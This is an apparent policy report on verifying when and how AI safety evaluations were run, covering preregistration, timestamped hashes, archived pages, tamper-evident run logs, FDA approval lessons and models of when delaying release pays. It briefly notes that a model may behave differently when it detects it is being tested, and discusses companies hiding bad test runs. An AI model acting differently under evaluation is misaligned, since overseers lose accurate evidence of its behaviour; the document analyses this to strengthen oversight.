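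STREAM asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered those criteria beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. In its sample answer, a developer gave UK AISI and CAISI five warning signs in advance and would have raised the model's risk level if at least three had appeared. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined stated such conditions concretely, though OpenAI sets thresholds internally and Anthropic publishes some for individual tests.

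Researchers can still change their analyses after registering them. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of harmful omissions in medical answers, includes a table of the registered analyses, the analyses the researchers ran, and the differences. They had planned to exclude empty answers, but instead counted those from GPT-5.2 as harmful. Under the original rules, the data supported their first prediction for five of the six models, all but GPT-5.2. Without the table, readers could not easily have learned that the result for GPT-5.2 depended on this change.

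A company could still run a test privately, see the result and then register the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests preventing this by registering a plan for models that nobody can test yet. The researchers filed their datasets, settings and exclusion rules on 25 March 2026, then applied them to six models released later. They state that none of the six existed when they filed, which is doubtful for the first, Grok 4.20, because xAI had opened it to the public as a beta in February. The method works only if the researchers could not have used the model before they registered.

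Heron's maker could apply this idea by registering its biology test before it finishes training the final snapshot. The maker could still test earlier snapshots and predict the final result, but it could not have seen that result when it registered the test.

Interest in registration is growing. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations. Two of its ten contributors work at the AI Office. The Manifund funding page *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims* notes that a January 2026 NIST draft compares setting criteria in advance to scientific registration.

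Developers can fairly object that a publicly registered plan may reveal dangerous questions, and that those questions may end up in the training data of later models. A company can avoid both problems by registering a code that reveals nothing about the plan but lets anyone check the plan later.

### Fixing a document without publishing it

The code is a hash, a short string that a public calculation produces from a file of any length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives 64 characters. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the string begins d7a8fbb3. If a full stop is added to the sentence, the string begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unpredictable file from its hash.

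The company can use this to commit to a plan or a report:

1. It saves the exact document and generates a long random value.
2. It puts the two together and calculates the hash.
3. It sends only the hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the date and a digital signature.
4. Later, it publishes the document and the random value, or shows them to a regulator.
5. Anyone who has them can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the timestamped hash.

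A reader can check a miniature version with a calculator. Heron's maker plans to delay the release if more than 12 of the 400 biology questions get harmful answers. It picks the random value 7351 and puts the 12 after it to make 735112. As a toy hash function, it squares 735112, divides by 9,973 and keeps the remainder, which is 4,699. It has 4,699 timestamped on 1 March.

In May the company reveals 7351 and 12, and the hospital also gets 4,699. If the company had claimed the limit was 20, the hospital would have squared 735120 and got a remainder of 8,388, which would not have matched.

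The random value keeps the limit secret until then. Without it, the company would have hashed 12 alone and published 144. A rival could have tried every limit from 0 to 400 and found the one that gave 144. Real plans are longer than a single number, but many are predictable enough to guess.

The toy function is far too weak for real use. If the company wanted to switch the limit to 20, it could claim that its random value had been 1026, because 102620 also leaves a remainder of 4,699. Such a match is easy to find because there are fewer than 10,000 possible remainders, whereas SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible results.

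A timestamped hash proves that a document existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but a company can timestamp invented results as easily as real ones. The hash also doesn't prove that the company wrote a test plan before running the test. If the plan is timestamped 1 March, the company could have run the biology test in February and written the plan to fit the results. It helps if the plan covers a model snapshot created after that date.

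The hash also cannot prove that the company registered every test. Heron's maker could commit to one plan with a limit of 12 and another with a limit of 20, then reveal whichever suited the result. A numbered public list of hashes would make this harder, especially if the company had to reveal the plan behind each hash by a set date. Readers would then notice any plan the company withheld, but they would still not know about tests it never put on the list.

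Anthropic already uses the method for software flaws. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published hashes of the details of many unrepaired flaws and promised to reveal the specifics once fixes were in place. Its public ledger now lists a hash for each finding, and Anthropic adds more information as the disclosure proceeds. Anthropic says the ledger's "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date when it calculated or first listed the hash, so an outsider can rely only on the date when someone else first saw the hash.

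Researchers have used hashes for evaluation plans too. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) put its predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts in one file before collecting any data. Its software recalculated the file's hash whenever someone saved a change to the project, and stopped a test if the provider returned an unexpected model name. This guards well against careless edits and switched aliases. To convince a sceptic, an outside party would also need to hold the original hash, because someone in control of the whole project could replace both the file and its stored hash. The model-name check still depends on the provider returning the right name.

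### Archived copies

Outsiders can use a hash to check whether a document has changed only if the company chose to make one. For ordinary web pages, they can use the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves dated copies. Abraham and Bucknall used copies from one, three, six and twelve months before their scoring date to reconstruct what companies had published.

Two archived copies of a page can narrow down a publication date. If the archive saved Heron's safety page without a system card on 9 May and with one on 13 May, the card probably appeared between those dates. This could settle uncertain dates, such as when Grok 4's card was first published.

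Archived copies also reveal unannounced edits. Suppose the copy from 13 May reports 9 harmful answers and the July version reports 6, with no entry in the change log. The company may have corrected a scoring error, but readers can ask why the number changed. They can also see whether the company removed a failed test from the card.

The archive does not save every page every day, and a company can block it. A missing copy is therefore weak evidence that a report did not exist. Readers can save the card themselves on launch day and timestamp a hash of it.

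### Access to the run logs

To find tests that a company never registered or published, someone has to look at its internal records. A run log records each test the company starts, and a useful one includes the exact model version, settings, questions, answers, time, and any failures or second attempts. Under the Evaluation Cards checklist, developers should keep logs complete enough for a third party to reconstruct what happened. They should also record departures from the plan and disclose any unreported tests of earlier versions.

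Suppose an auditor finds that Heron's maker ran the biology test 14 times and reported one result. Ten of the other runs crashed, and three finished with 15, 18 and 21 harmful answers. If the company improved the safeguards after those three, reporting only the last result could be fair. But if all four completed runs used the same version, the company picked the best result. The auditor can tell which happened from the log, but not from the system card, which leaves out the other runs.

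A dishonest company could delete records of bad test runs from its evaluation log before an auditor arrives. Companies can make such deletions detectable by chaining the log, which means including the previous entry's hash in each new entry. Changing or removing an entry then changes every hash after it. If a company has the latest hash timestamped each night, it cannot change a March entry in May without producing a mismatch with the timestamped hashes. Chaining cannot reveal tests that staff never logged. An auditor who suspects that staff ran unlogged tests can compare the log with records of how much computing each team used.

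The public cannot see most of these logs, because they contain dangerous answers and commercial secrets. But the auditor could publish the number of runs, the versions tested and whether any relevant result is missing from the card. STREAM similarly lets a developer omit sensitive details if it shows them to an independent third party that vouches for them in the report.

Auditors also need time to read what they get. Anthropic had records of its agents' break-ins for months before it reviewed them in full. The AI Office can demand such records, but elsewhere an auditor usually needs the company's consent.

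The methods close different gaps:

| Method | Date | Version | Missing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing statement in the system card | Gives the company's account | No help | No help |
| Snapshot identifier | No help | Links the report to a fixed version, if the provider serves what it names | No help |
| Registration before the test | Shows when the company filed the plan | Fixes which version the company promised to test | Exposes registered tests that the company did not report |
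| Timestamped hash | Proves the document existed by then | Fixes what the document stated about the version | Helps only with a public list that the company must open |
| Archived copies | Narrow down when a report appeared | Show which version the report named at the time | Expose results the company later removed |
| Run logs open to an auditor | Show when each logged run took place | Show which version each run used | Expose unreported runs, if staff logged them |

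## What drug approval shows about deadlines and late evidence

An auditor with access to Heron's run logs could learn that its maker had left three biology tests with worse results out of the system card. American drug regulators have had this kind of access for decades. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, commit in advance to a method of analysis, and hand over the raw data afterwards.

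This has made the FDA a popular comparison in AI policy. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, used it to describe the administration's plan for testing AI models. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, objected that the draft plan was voluntary and gave the testing to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian regulator. The executive order Trump signed in June kept both features, so the comparison is a poor description of current US policy. The FDA is more useful as a source of evidence, because it has made well over a thousand dated decisions on new drugs and researchers can see what happened to the drugs afterwards.

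### Approvals just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for most others, which Congress cut to 10 months in 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

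*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) examines how review deadlines changed the timing of FDA decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. It calculates, for each month of review, how likely a drug still waiting was to win approval. For priority drugs subject to the deadlines, the approval rate in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth and nearly twelve times the rate in the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, the rate in the sixth month was lower than in either of those months. Approvals of ordinary drugs also clustered around their deadline, and the cluster shifted when the deadline changed.

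It is much harder to establish whether the rush made drugs less safe. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later received a black-box warning, the most prominent kind on a drug label, or left the market for safety reasons. They reported such problems with 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

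FDA staff then found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but replied in a 151-page memo that the FDA's own records were also missing many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. These are roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified cases could change the result noticeably.

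The 2011 paper covered a longer period and controlled for the disease, the year, the company's experience and the drug's novelty. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when officials and the company should be working out the label's warnings and how to manage the risks.

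Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They said Carpenter's paper had clear data errors and omitted obvious confounding variables, and that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they had dealt with both. Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, so each side was defending earlier work. Difficulty is one natural confounder, since a drug with an ambiguous safety record takes longer to review and is more likely to run up against the deadline. But difficulty alone should make drugs approved after the deadline look at least as bad as those approved just before it, and the later approvals were in Carpenter's comparison group. It seems safe to conclude that deadlines change when officials decide, while the effect on safety is plausible but unproven.

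Officials also hurry approvals when no formal deadline requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. The drugs approved in those surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The FDA's formal deadlines did not explain the pattern, according to *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* in Becker's Hospital Review. The FDA responded that almost 40% of its approvals came in December before the 1992 law and that approvals have been more spread out since, so the law's formal deadlines may have reduced the informal pressure to finish by the end of the year.

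The three economists suggest spreading approvals more evenly through the year. They also suggest a "holding tank", described in the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, in which some drugs approved during a busy period get a second review before the final go-ahead.

### What the FDA saw and what doctors read

The FDA in principle sees every trial behind a drug application, while doctors mostly see what appears in journals. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) measured the difference for 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. They collected the agency's reviews of 74 trials involving 12,564 patients and searched for a journal article on each. When they found none, they wrote to ask the manufacturer whether it had published the results.

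| The FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have found 48 positive ones, or 94%, but the FDA had judged only 51% of the full set of trials positive. The journals also made the drugs look more effective. The effect size, which is the gap between drug and placebo in standard deviations, was 0.41 in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The drugs still beat the placebo, but by about a quarter less than in the articles.

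Eleven of the misleading articles reported trials that had failed on their main outcome, which the companies had specified to the FDA in advance. Nine of these articles omitted the result for that outcome, and two reported it after a more flattering one. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the overall bias came from companies not submitting their results and how much came from journals rejecting them.

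The FDA had a full record, including the negative results, before it approved each drug, but the public record stayed wrong for up to two decades. For the eight older drugs, the researchers had to get paper copies of the FDA's reviews from colleagues who had used freedom of information law.

Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The inflation in effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05.

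However, the average obscures the case of the antidepressant vilazodone. The FDA saw seven trials of the drug, two positive and five negative, and only the two positive ones were published in a journal. Four drugs from a single class are also not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from new rules.

Two such rules came in the years before these drugs. Trial registration became widely required in 2005, and a 2007 federal law required companies and universities to post the results of most drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website. They have one year after they finish collecting data on the main outcome, or up to three years if the FDA has not yet approved the product.

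Compliance has been poor. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that of 4,209 trials with results due, 41% had met the one-year deadline and 64% had posted results at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but regulators had not imposed any by then. An unenforced deadline still seems better than none, because researchers can count the trials that missed it.

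### Approval before the full evidence

Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease with few treatments before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or feel better. The FDA relies on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that is "reasonably likely to predict" such a benefit, such as tumour shrinkage for a cancer drug. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real, usually while the drug is on sale.

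The early evidence often comes from few patients. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* looked at 133 accelerated cancer drug approvals with known outcomes. The median trial behind them had 130 patients. By the rule of three, if none of those patients had a particular side effect, it could still affect up to about one patient in 43. The FDA later gave full approval to 77%, and the other 23% were withdrawn.

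In 2008 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it slowed tumour growth a little. The confirmatory trial did not show that it helped women live longer, and the agency revoked the approval in 2011. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* recounts that the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 and withdrew it in 2023, after the confirmatory trial found no meaningful benefit. That trial's results had come out in 2019, about four years before the withdrawal.

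Many confirmatory trials run late. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) counted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and almost 12 years late. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

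*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* gives a more favorable account of the same period. It counts only the 30 approvals that had waited more than 3.2 years, the median time to full approval, and finds that 22 were on schedule. But 12 of those 22 were on a revised schedule, which means the company had already been given more time. The inspector general's measure is better for judging how long patients waited, since a new deadline does not bring the evidence any sooner. Some original deadlines were generous too. According to *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*, the FDA gave the maker of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug it approved in 2021, nine years to finish its confirmatory trial.

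A company with a drug on sale has little reason to hurry a trial that might end those sales. Patients also become harder to recruit, because few people will risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. Among the 133 cancer approvals, a quarter of the confirmatory trials had not begun when the FDA approved the drugs.

In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Under the agency's draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), enrolment must have started, the completion date must be consistent with prompt work, and the company's progress must give the FDA enough assurance that the trial will finish on time. If recruitment is likely to fall sharply after approval, the agency may require full enrolment first. It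 may make exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that depend on a future event such as an outbreak.

The law also requires progress reports about every 180 days and lets the FDA withdraw a drug's approval faster if the company delays its confirmatory trials. The agency was already applying a similar standard before it wrote the guidance. According to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*, the FDA turned down the cancer drug odronextamab in March 2024 because of the state of enrolment in its confirmatory trials. An executive at Regeneron, the drug's manufacturer, complained that nobody had defined "well underway". It is too early to say how much the change has reduced delays, since confirming a cancer drug's benefit takes about three years.

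### How an AI model differs from a drug

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine approval regulation, meaning a licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. They think a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly because regulators would struggle to define the product, the possible harms are deeply uncertain and can spread, and several companies may share responsibility for one model over its life. They expect better tests and experience with other AI rules to ease some of these problems. *Certified Safe*, which cites their paper, is more favourable and calls for "earnest consideration" of approval, but it lists groundwork that a government should pursue before applying it to frontier models.

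For timing, the biggest difference between drugs and AI models is that a drug stays the same. Patients are prescribed the same chemical that was tested in the trial, so a result that arrives three years late still describes what people are taking. Heron's maker retrains it within weeks of general release, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6 became generally available. The results of a three-year confirmatory study of either model would mostly be of historical interest. But frequent releases also mean frequent decisions, and late evidence about one model can at least inform the decision on the next.

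A drug also has a defined use. The FDA approves it for a particular condition, which determines the main outcome the trial measures. Doctors can prescribe it for other conditions, but the approved use is still defined. The FDA has also approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, each with an intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no such defined use, so Heron could pass its biology test and still be dangerously good at hacking. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from a report in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that generative AI tools can do so many tasks that they "seriously challenge the traditional intended use framework".

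The third difficulty is that trials can't test an AI model's harms as directly as a drug's effects. Researchers can randomly give patients a drug or a placebo and compare the results. They could also have volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task with or without Heron, but they can't run a trial in which criminals attack hospitals. Most of a drug's side effects fall on the people who take it, whereas the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model. Unlike a drug, Heron may also behave differently if it picks up signs that it is being tested. But AI testing is much faster than drug testing, so a developer has less excuse than a drug company for releasing a product before the planned tests are finished.

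### Which lessons about timing carry over

The finding that decisions bunch before a deadline probably applies to AI, because it concerns the people deciding rather than the product. The FDA's time limits don't apply, and the consequence of missing one is different. A drug stays off the market if the FDA runs out of time, but a developer can release its model if American officials don't finish within their voluntary 30-day testing period. AI testers are therefore under less pressure to say yes and more likely to be ignored. The December surge is a closer match for the company's own committee, which has to decide about Heron three days before an announced launch.

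The strongest lesson comes from the selective reporting that Turner found in antidepressant trials. An AI developer can be just as selective, and it can run far more tests than a drug company can. An AI model also has no single intended use, and so no obvious main outcome. A developer that has not named one in advance can put its best score first without breaking any rule. The FDA held the full antidepressant results for years while doctors read a more favorable version, which suggests that confidential Model Reports and classified government tests will not correct this by themselves.

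Under the law on posting trial results, the deadline runs from when a trial finishes collecting its main data, though the company can get an extension while it waits for approval. Most AI rules lack this useful feature. California's SB 53, for example, ties its deadline to deployment.

The useful lesson from accelerated approval is that a regulator can insist on a further study most effectively before it approves a product. A promise to do the study later is weak even when the law requires it. The recruitment problem may also apply to AI. A study of how much Heron helps novices with laboratory work needs a comparison group without access to such a model, and those people will be harder to find once everyone has one. But follow-up studies for AI would have to take weeks instead of years, and any scheme for conditional release would need to allow for that.

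A government could act faster on AI than the four years it took to get Makena off the market, since Fable 5 went offline within hours of the order. Downloadable weights, though, are harder to withdraw than a drug. The FDA can get unsold stock off pharmacy shelves, and patients eventually finish the tablets they have at home, but copies of a model can be used indefinitely.

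## When waiting for more evidence is worth the delay

On 20 April, as the company's leaders meet to decide whether to release Heron, the outside testers ask for four more weeks to finish their hacking exercise. They have found nothing alarming so far. The extra testing might prevent a serious failure, or it might find nothing and delay everyone's access to a useful model by a month. The company makes this decision itself, but a regulator with the power to approve Heron would have to weigh the same possibilities.

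### A simple decision model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. It measures costs and benefits in units of one week's benefit from having Heron available.

| Symbol | Meaning | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that Heron has a serious flaw | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| s | Chance that the test finds the flaw | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| h | Harm per week if Heron is released with the flaw | 20 | 2 |
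| D | Weeks until someone would find the flaw in use | 6 | 1 |
| w | Cost of withdrawing Heron after release | 50 | 2 |
| b | Benefit per week of release | 1 | 1 |
| T | Weeks the test takes | 4 | 4 |
| f | Chance of a false alarm if Heron is sound | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| R | Weeks lost to a false alarm | 4 | 4 |

If Heron has the flaw and the test finds it, waiting saves the harm that Heron would have done until someone noticed, plus the cost of withdrawing a model that customers depend on. In return, everyone goes without Heron during the test, and perhaps for longer if there is a false alarm. Waiting pays if:

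q·s·(h·D + w) > b·T + (1 − q)·f·b·R

In the first example, the left side is 0.1 × 0.7 × (20 × 6 + 50) = 11.9 and the right side is 1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 4.36, so the company should wait. In the second, the left side is 0.1 × 0.7 × (2 × 1 + 2) = 0.28, so the company should release Heron and fix the flaw if it finds one. Waiting would be a mistake even if the company were certain Heron had the flaw, because the left side would rise only to 2.8.

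With the other numbers from the first example, waiting is worth the delay if q, the chance of a flaw, is above about 3.7%, or one in 27. Nobody knows q for a new model, but the leaders only need to decide whether Heron's is above or below that threshold.

Whether waiting is better depends on how quickly the company would detect the flaw. If the mild flaw in the second example went unnoticed for a year, the left side would be 7.42 and waiting would be better. This holds whenever detection takes longer than about 30 weeks. But if the company could catch the serious flaw within half a week, it would do slightly better to release Heron and watch it closely (4.2 against 4.36).

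If the company publishes Heron's weights, finding the flaw does not end the harm, because nobody can recall the copies. D then has to cover the time until the harm stops, which may be years. Some harm happens all at once, such as an attack that cuts off a city's power, so even fast detection comes too late. That loss has to go into the brackets as a one-time amount. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* does something similar by adding a one-time loss for open-weight releases to the loss from ordinary misuse.

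Whether to wait also depends on whose losses count. Suppose nine-tenths of the harm in the first example falls on people outside the company, and the company ignores it. The company's h is then 2 instead of 20, and the left side drops to 4.34, just low enough for it to launch. A regulator counting all the harm would wait.

Suppose the company waits and the test finds nothing. The chance of a flaw falls from 10% to about 3.6%, just below the threshold, so a second test of the same kind would not be worth another four weeks. Each clean result makes the next test less valuable, and at some point the company should stop testing.

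### Who controls when testing stops

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how one person should decide whether to wait for more evidence. The tester sets an upper and a lower threshold for confidence in the product and keeps testing while confidence lies between them. The product goes ahead if confidence reaches the upper threshold, and the tester abandons it if confidence falls to the lower one.

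In practice, the company usually runs the tests and someone else judges the results. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, divide Wald's problem this way between a company and a regulator. A product is either good or bad, and both sides start with the same estimate of the odds that it is good. The company pays for the research, whose results are public, and gains from approval whether or not the product is good. The regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Delay is bad for both, and approval is permanent.

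They compare three arrangements:

- **The company controls the research.** It asks for approval once, and the regulator must say yes or no.
- **The regulator can keep asking for more.** It has not said in advance how much evidence will be enough.
- **The regulator sets the standard before research starts** and keeps to it.

A company that controls testing stops as soon as the regulator is barely willing to approve. Suppose approving a good product is worth 1 to the regulator and approving a bad one is worth −4, so it will approve once it is 80% confident the product is good. If 60% of products are good and testing is free and instant, the company can get 75 of every 100 products approved, including 15 bad ones. A regulator that set the standard in advance would insist on certainty and approve only the 60 good ones.

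When testing is expensive or delay is costly, the company abandons some good products too early, because it pays for the research but gets only part of the value. A tougher standard makes it give up even sooner. The regulator, which doesn't pay for the tests, tends to ask for too many. If the costs are high enough, society does better with the company in control, despite the extra bad products. Both sides always do better if the regulator sets the standard in advance, because it then chooses a somewhat lower one to keep the company testing.

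Most tests cost little compared with training a frontier model, which favours the regulator's standard. But models go out of date within months, so delay uses up much of their useful life, which favours the company's. Under both arrangements, the regulator can refuse approval. No American or EU authority routinely has that power over general-purpose models, so the result does not support leaving release entirely to the developer.

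### Releasing first and watching

Some things can only be learned from use. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) consider a regulator that can learn more only by letting an activity start. They find that the regulator should block the activity beforehand only if its expected effect on society is negative and undoing it later would cost more than a certain amount.

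Suppose an activity has a 40% chance of bringing society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and a 60% chance of doing 10 worth of harm in each. On average, it loses 2 per period. But if the regulator allows it for one period and then stops it if it proves harmful, the expected result over both periods is −2 + 0.4 × 10 − 0.6k, where k is the cost of stopping it. This is positive if k is below about 3.3. If the second period lasts three times as long, the limit rises to about 16.7, because there is more time to benefit from what the regulator has learned.

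If a developer replaces a model after two months, the second period is short, so releasing first and learning later is less attractive.

The threat of a later reversal can deter companies from worthwhile projects, so a regulator may sometimes do better to promise not to reopen a decision. A company facing this threat can also deliberately make reversal harder. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook did this by integrating WhatsApp with its own platform after buying it. Heron's maker could do the same by encouraging hospitals to build Heron into their record systems.

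*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) combines testing before launch with learning afterwards. As in the 2019 paper, the product is good or bad and the results are public, but now the regulator can withdraw the product at no cost. The company earns the same income whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would launch at once without testing and never withdraw the product.

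The ideal policy sets three bars for evidence, including one for launch and one for withdrawal. The bar for withdrawal is no higher than the bar for launch, so a product may stay on sale with evidence that would not have got it approved. Because withdrawal is permanent in this model, it makes sense to see whether the bad news continues before withdrawing the product.

How to reach those bars depends mainly on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker:

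- If the maker captures all the benefit, making it pay for all the harm is enough. It then has the right reasons to test, launch and withdraw.
- If others get a modest share, the regulator should control launch and withdrawal, and some liability should discourage wasteful testing.
- If others get a large share, the regulator should drop liability and set lenient bars for both launch and withdrawal. Otherwise the company may abandon a product that society needs. Henry and colleagues give vaccines for a new disease as an example.

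AI models probably bring large benefits to people other than their makers, which seems to put them in the last group. Leniency helps that group by keeping companies from abandoning good products during testing. This reason for leniency is weaker for AI than for vaccines, because a developer that has spent heavily on training a frontier model is unlikely to scrap it over burdensome tests. Liability is also limited, since a company cannot pay for damage that far exceeds its assets.

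### Assumptions that AI strains

In both approval models, a product is either good or bad and stays that way. Heron may be excellent for hospitals but dangerous when hackers use it, and it can become more dangerous overnight if someone posts a jailbreak.

Henry and Ottaviani also assume that the results are public. They note that their conclusions would still hold if the company saw the results privately, as long as it could prove what it found and the regulator knew how long the research had lasted. Outsiders rarely know how long an AI developer's research has lasted.

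Real models fall between the papers' assumptions about reversing an approval. A developer can take a hosted model offline in hours, but doing so burdens its customers, which the 2022 paper leaves out. Publishing a model's weights is closer to the permanent approval in the 2019 paper.

Postponing a release does not remove the risk of using a model internally, although the papers treat the time before launch as harmless. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) therefore recommends testing models earlier and forecasting their abilities better, rather than adding more tests just before release.

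### Arguments for and against earlier disclosure

A developer can disclose results earlier without releasing the model later. If Heron's maker shares its biology result on 30 March, when it first understands the result, outsiders have three weeks to point out a badly designed question or a missing test before the leaders decide. In the decision model, this makes the test more likely to find a flaw. Defenders also know what to look for after release, which shortens the time a flaw stays hidden.

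The most common objection to disclosing evaluations before release is delay, because writing a careful report takes time and outsiders may ask for more tests. Much of this work can happen while the company is still training the model, but early results can go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pausing AI development for safety research, weighs the future danger that a pause removes against the danger that continues during it. Knowledge gained early protects more of the later development but may apply less well to later models. In the paper's basic scenario, the earliest pause is best. A later pause is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and knowledge gained earlier would have become less applicable. Similarly, a test of a March snapshot is most useful if the final model is similar.

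A second worry is that delay hurts defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that holding a model back delays only people who have no other way to get similar abilities. In its baseline, which uses assumed figures, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43. After a year, 61% of those attackers would have a substitute but only 50% of the defenders, so immediate release would give access to another 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders. But it would also help almost all the opportunistic criminals, who have few other sources, so the paper does not conclude that release is always better.

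The usual reply is to give defenders the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race between someone patching a software flaw and someone exploiting it. The defender has more to do because a patch needs testing before it ships. If both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, the paper's estimates imply that the attacker has a working exploit after about seven weeks, while the defender ships a patch after about ten. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly twelve weeks, so the defender ships the patch first. The patch then needs about nine more weeks to reach every system.

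The best head start works out to about 12 weeks for one flaw and 24 weeks for two at once. These figures are fragile because the ability estimates behind them came from five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the penalty for delay themselves. The basic point that a head start helps defenders is more convincing. Mozilla reportedly used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release. A head start also gives the developer time to finish its tests, so defenders can benefit while the developer waits for more evidence.

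Early disclosure can help attackers too. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* warns against posting powerful jailbreaks on social media before the developer has fixed them. This risk is a reason to limit who sees the details, but not to withhold them from everyone. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose a clearing house that would collect evidence of dangerous abilities from developers and others, then pass the important reports to people who can prepare defences. It could receive a report long before the public did. The list of recipients would have to be short, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

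The hardest objection to answer is that companies may avoid tests whose results they would have to report. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show how this could happen. Suppose a test costs 3 and is equally likely to show that a product is safe or dangerous. A company earns 16 if customers know the product is safe, 6 if they know it is dangerous, and 10 if they know it is untested. If the company must disclose the result, testing raises its average earnings from 10 to 11, which is less than the cost of the test, so it doesn't test.

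If disclosure is voluntary, customers are a little suspicious of silence, and a silent company earns 9. Testing brings in 16 half the time, when the results are good, and 9 the other half, when the company keeps bad results quiet. The average is 12.5, which is 3.5 more than the company would earn by staying silent without testing, so it tests. The public hears only the good results, but under the compulsory rule it would have heard nothing. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society.

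One reply is to require developers to run the tests as well as disclose the results. If a government could do that perfectly, Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be better. But regulators rarely know enough to choose the right tests. American rules required bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. A fixed list of AI tests would have similar gaps and might omit the next dangerous ability.

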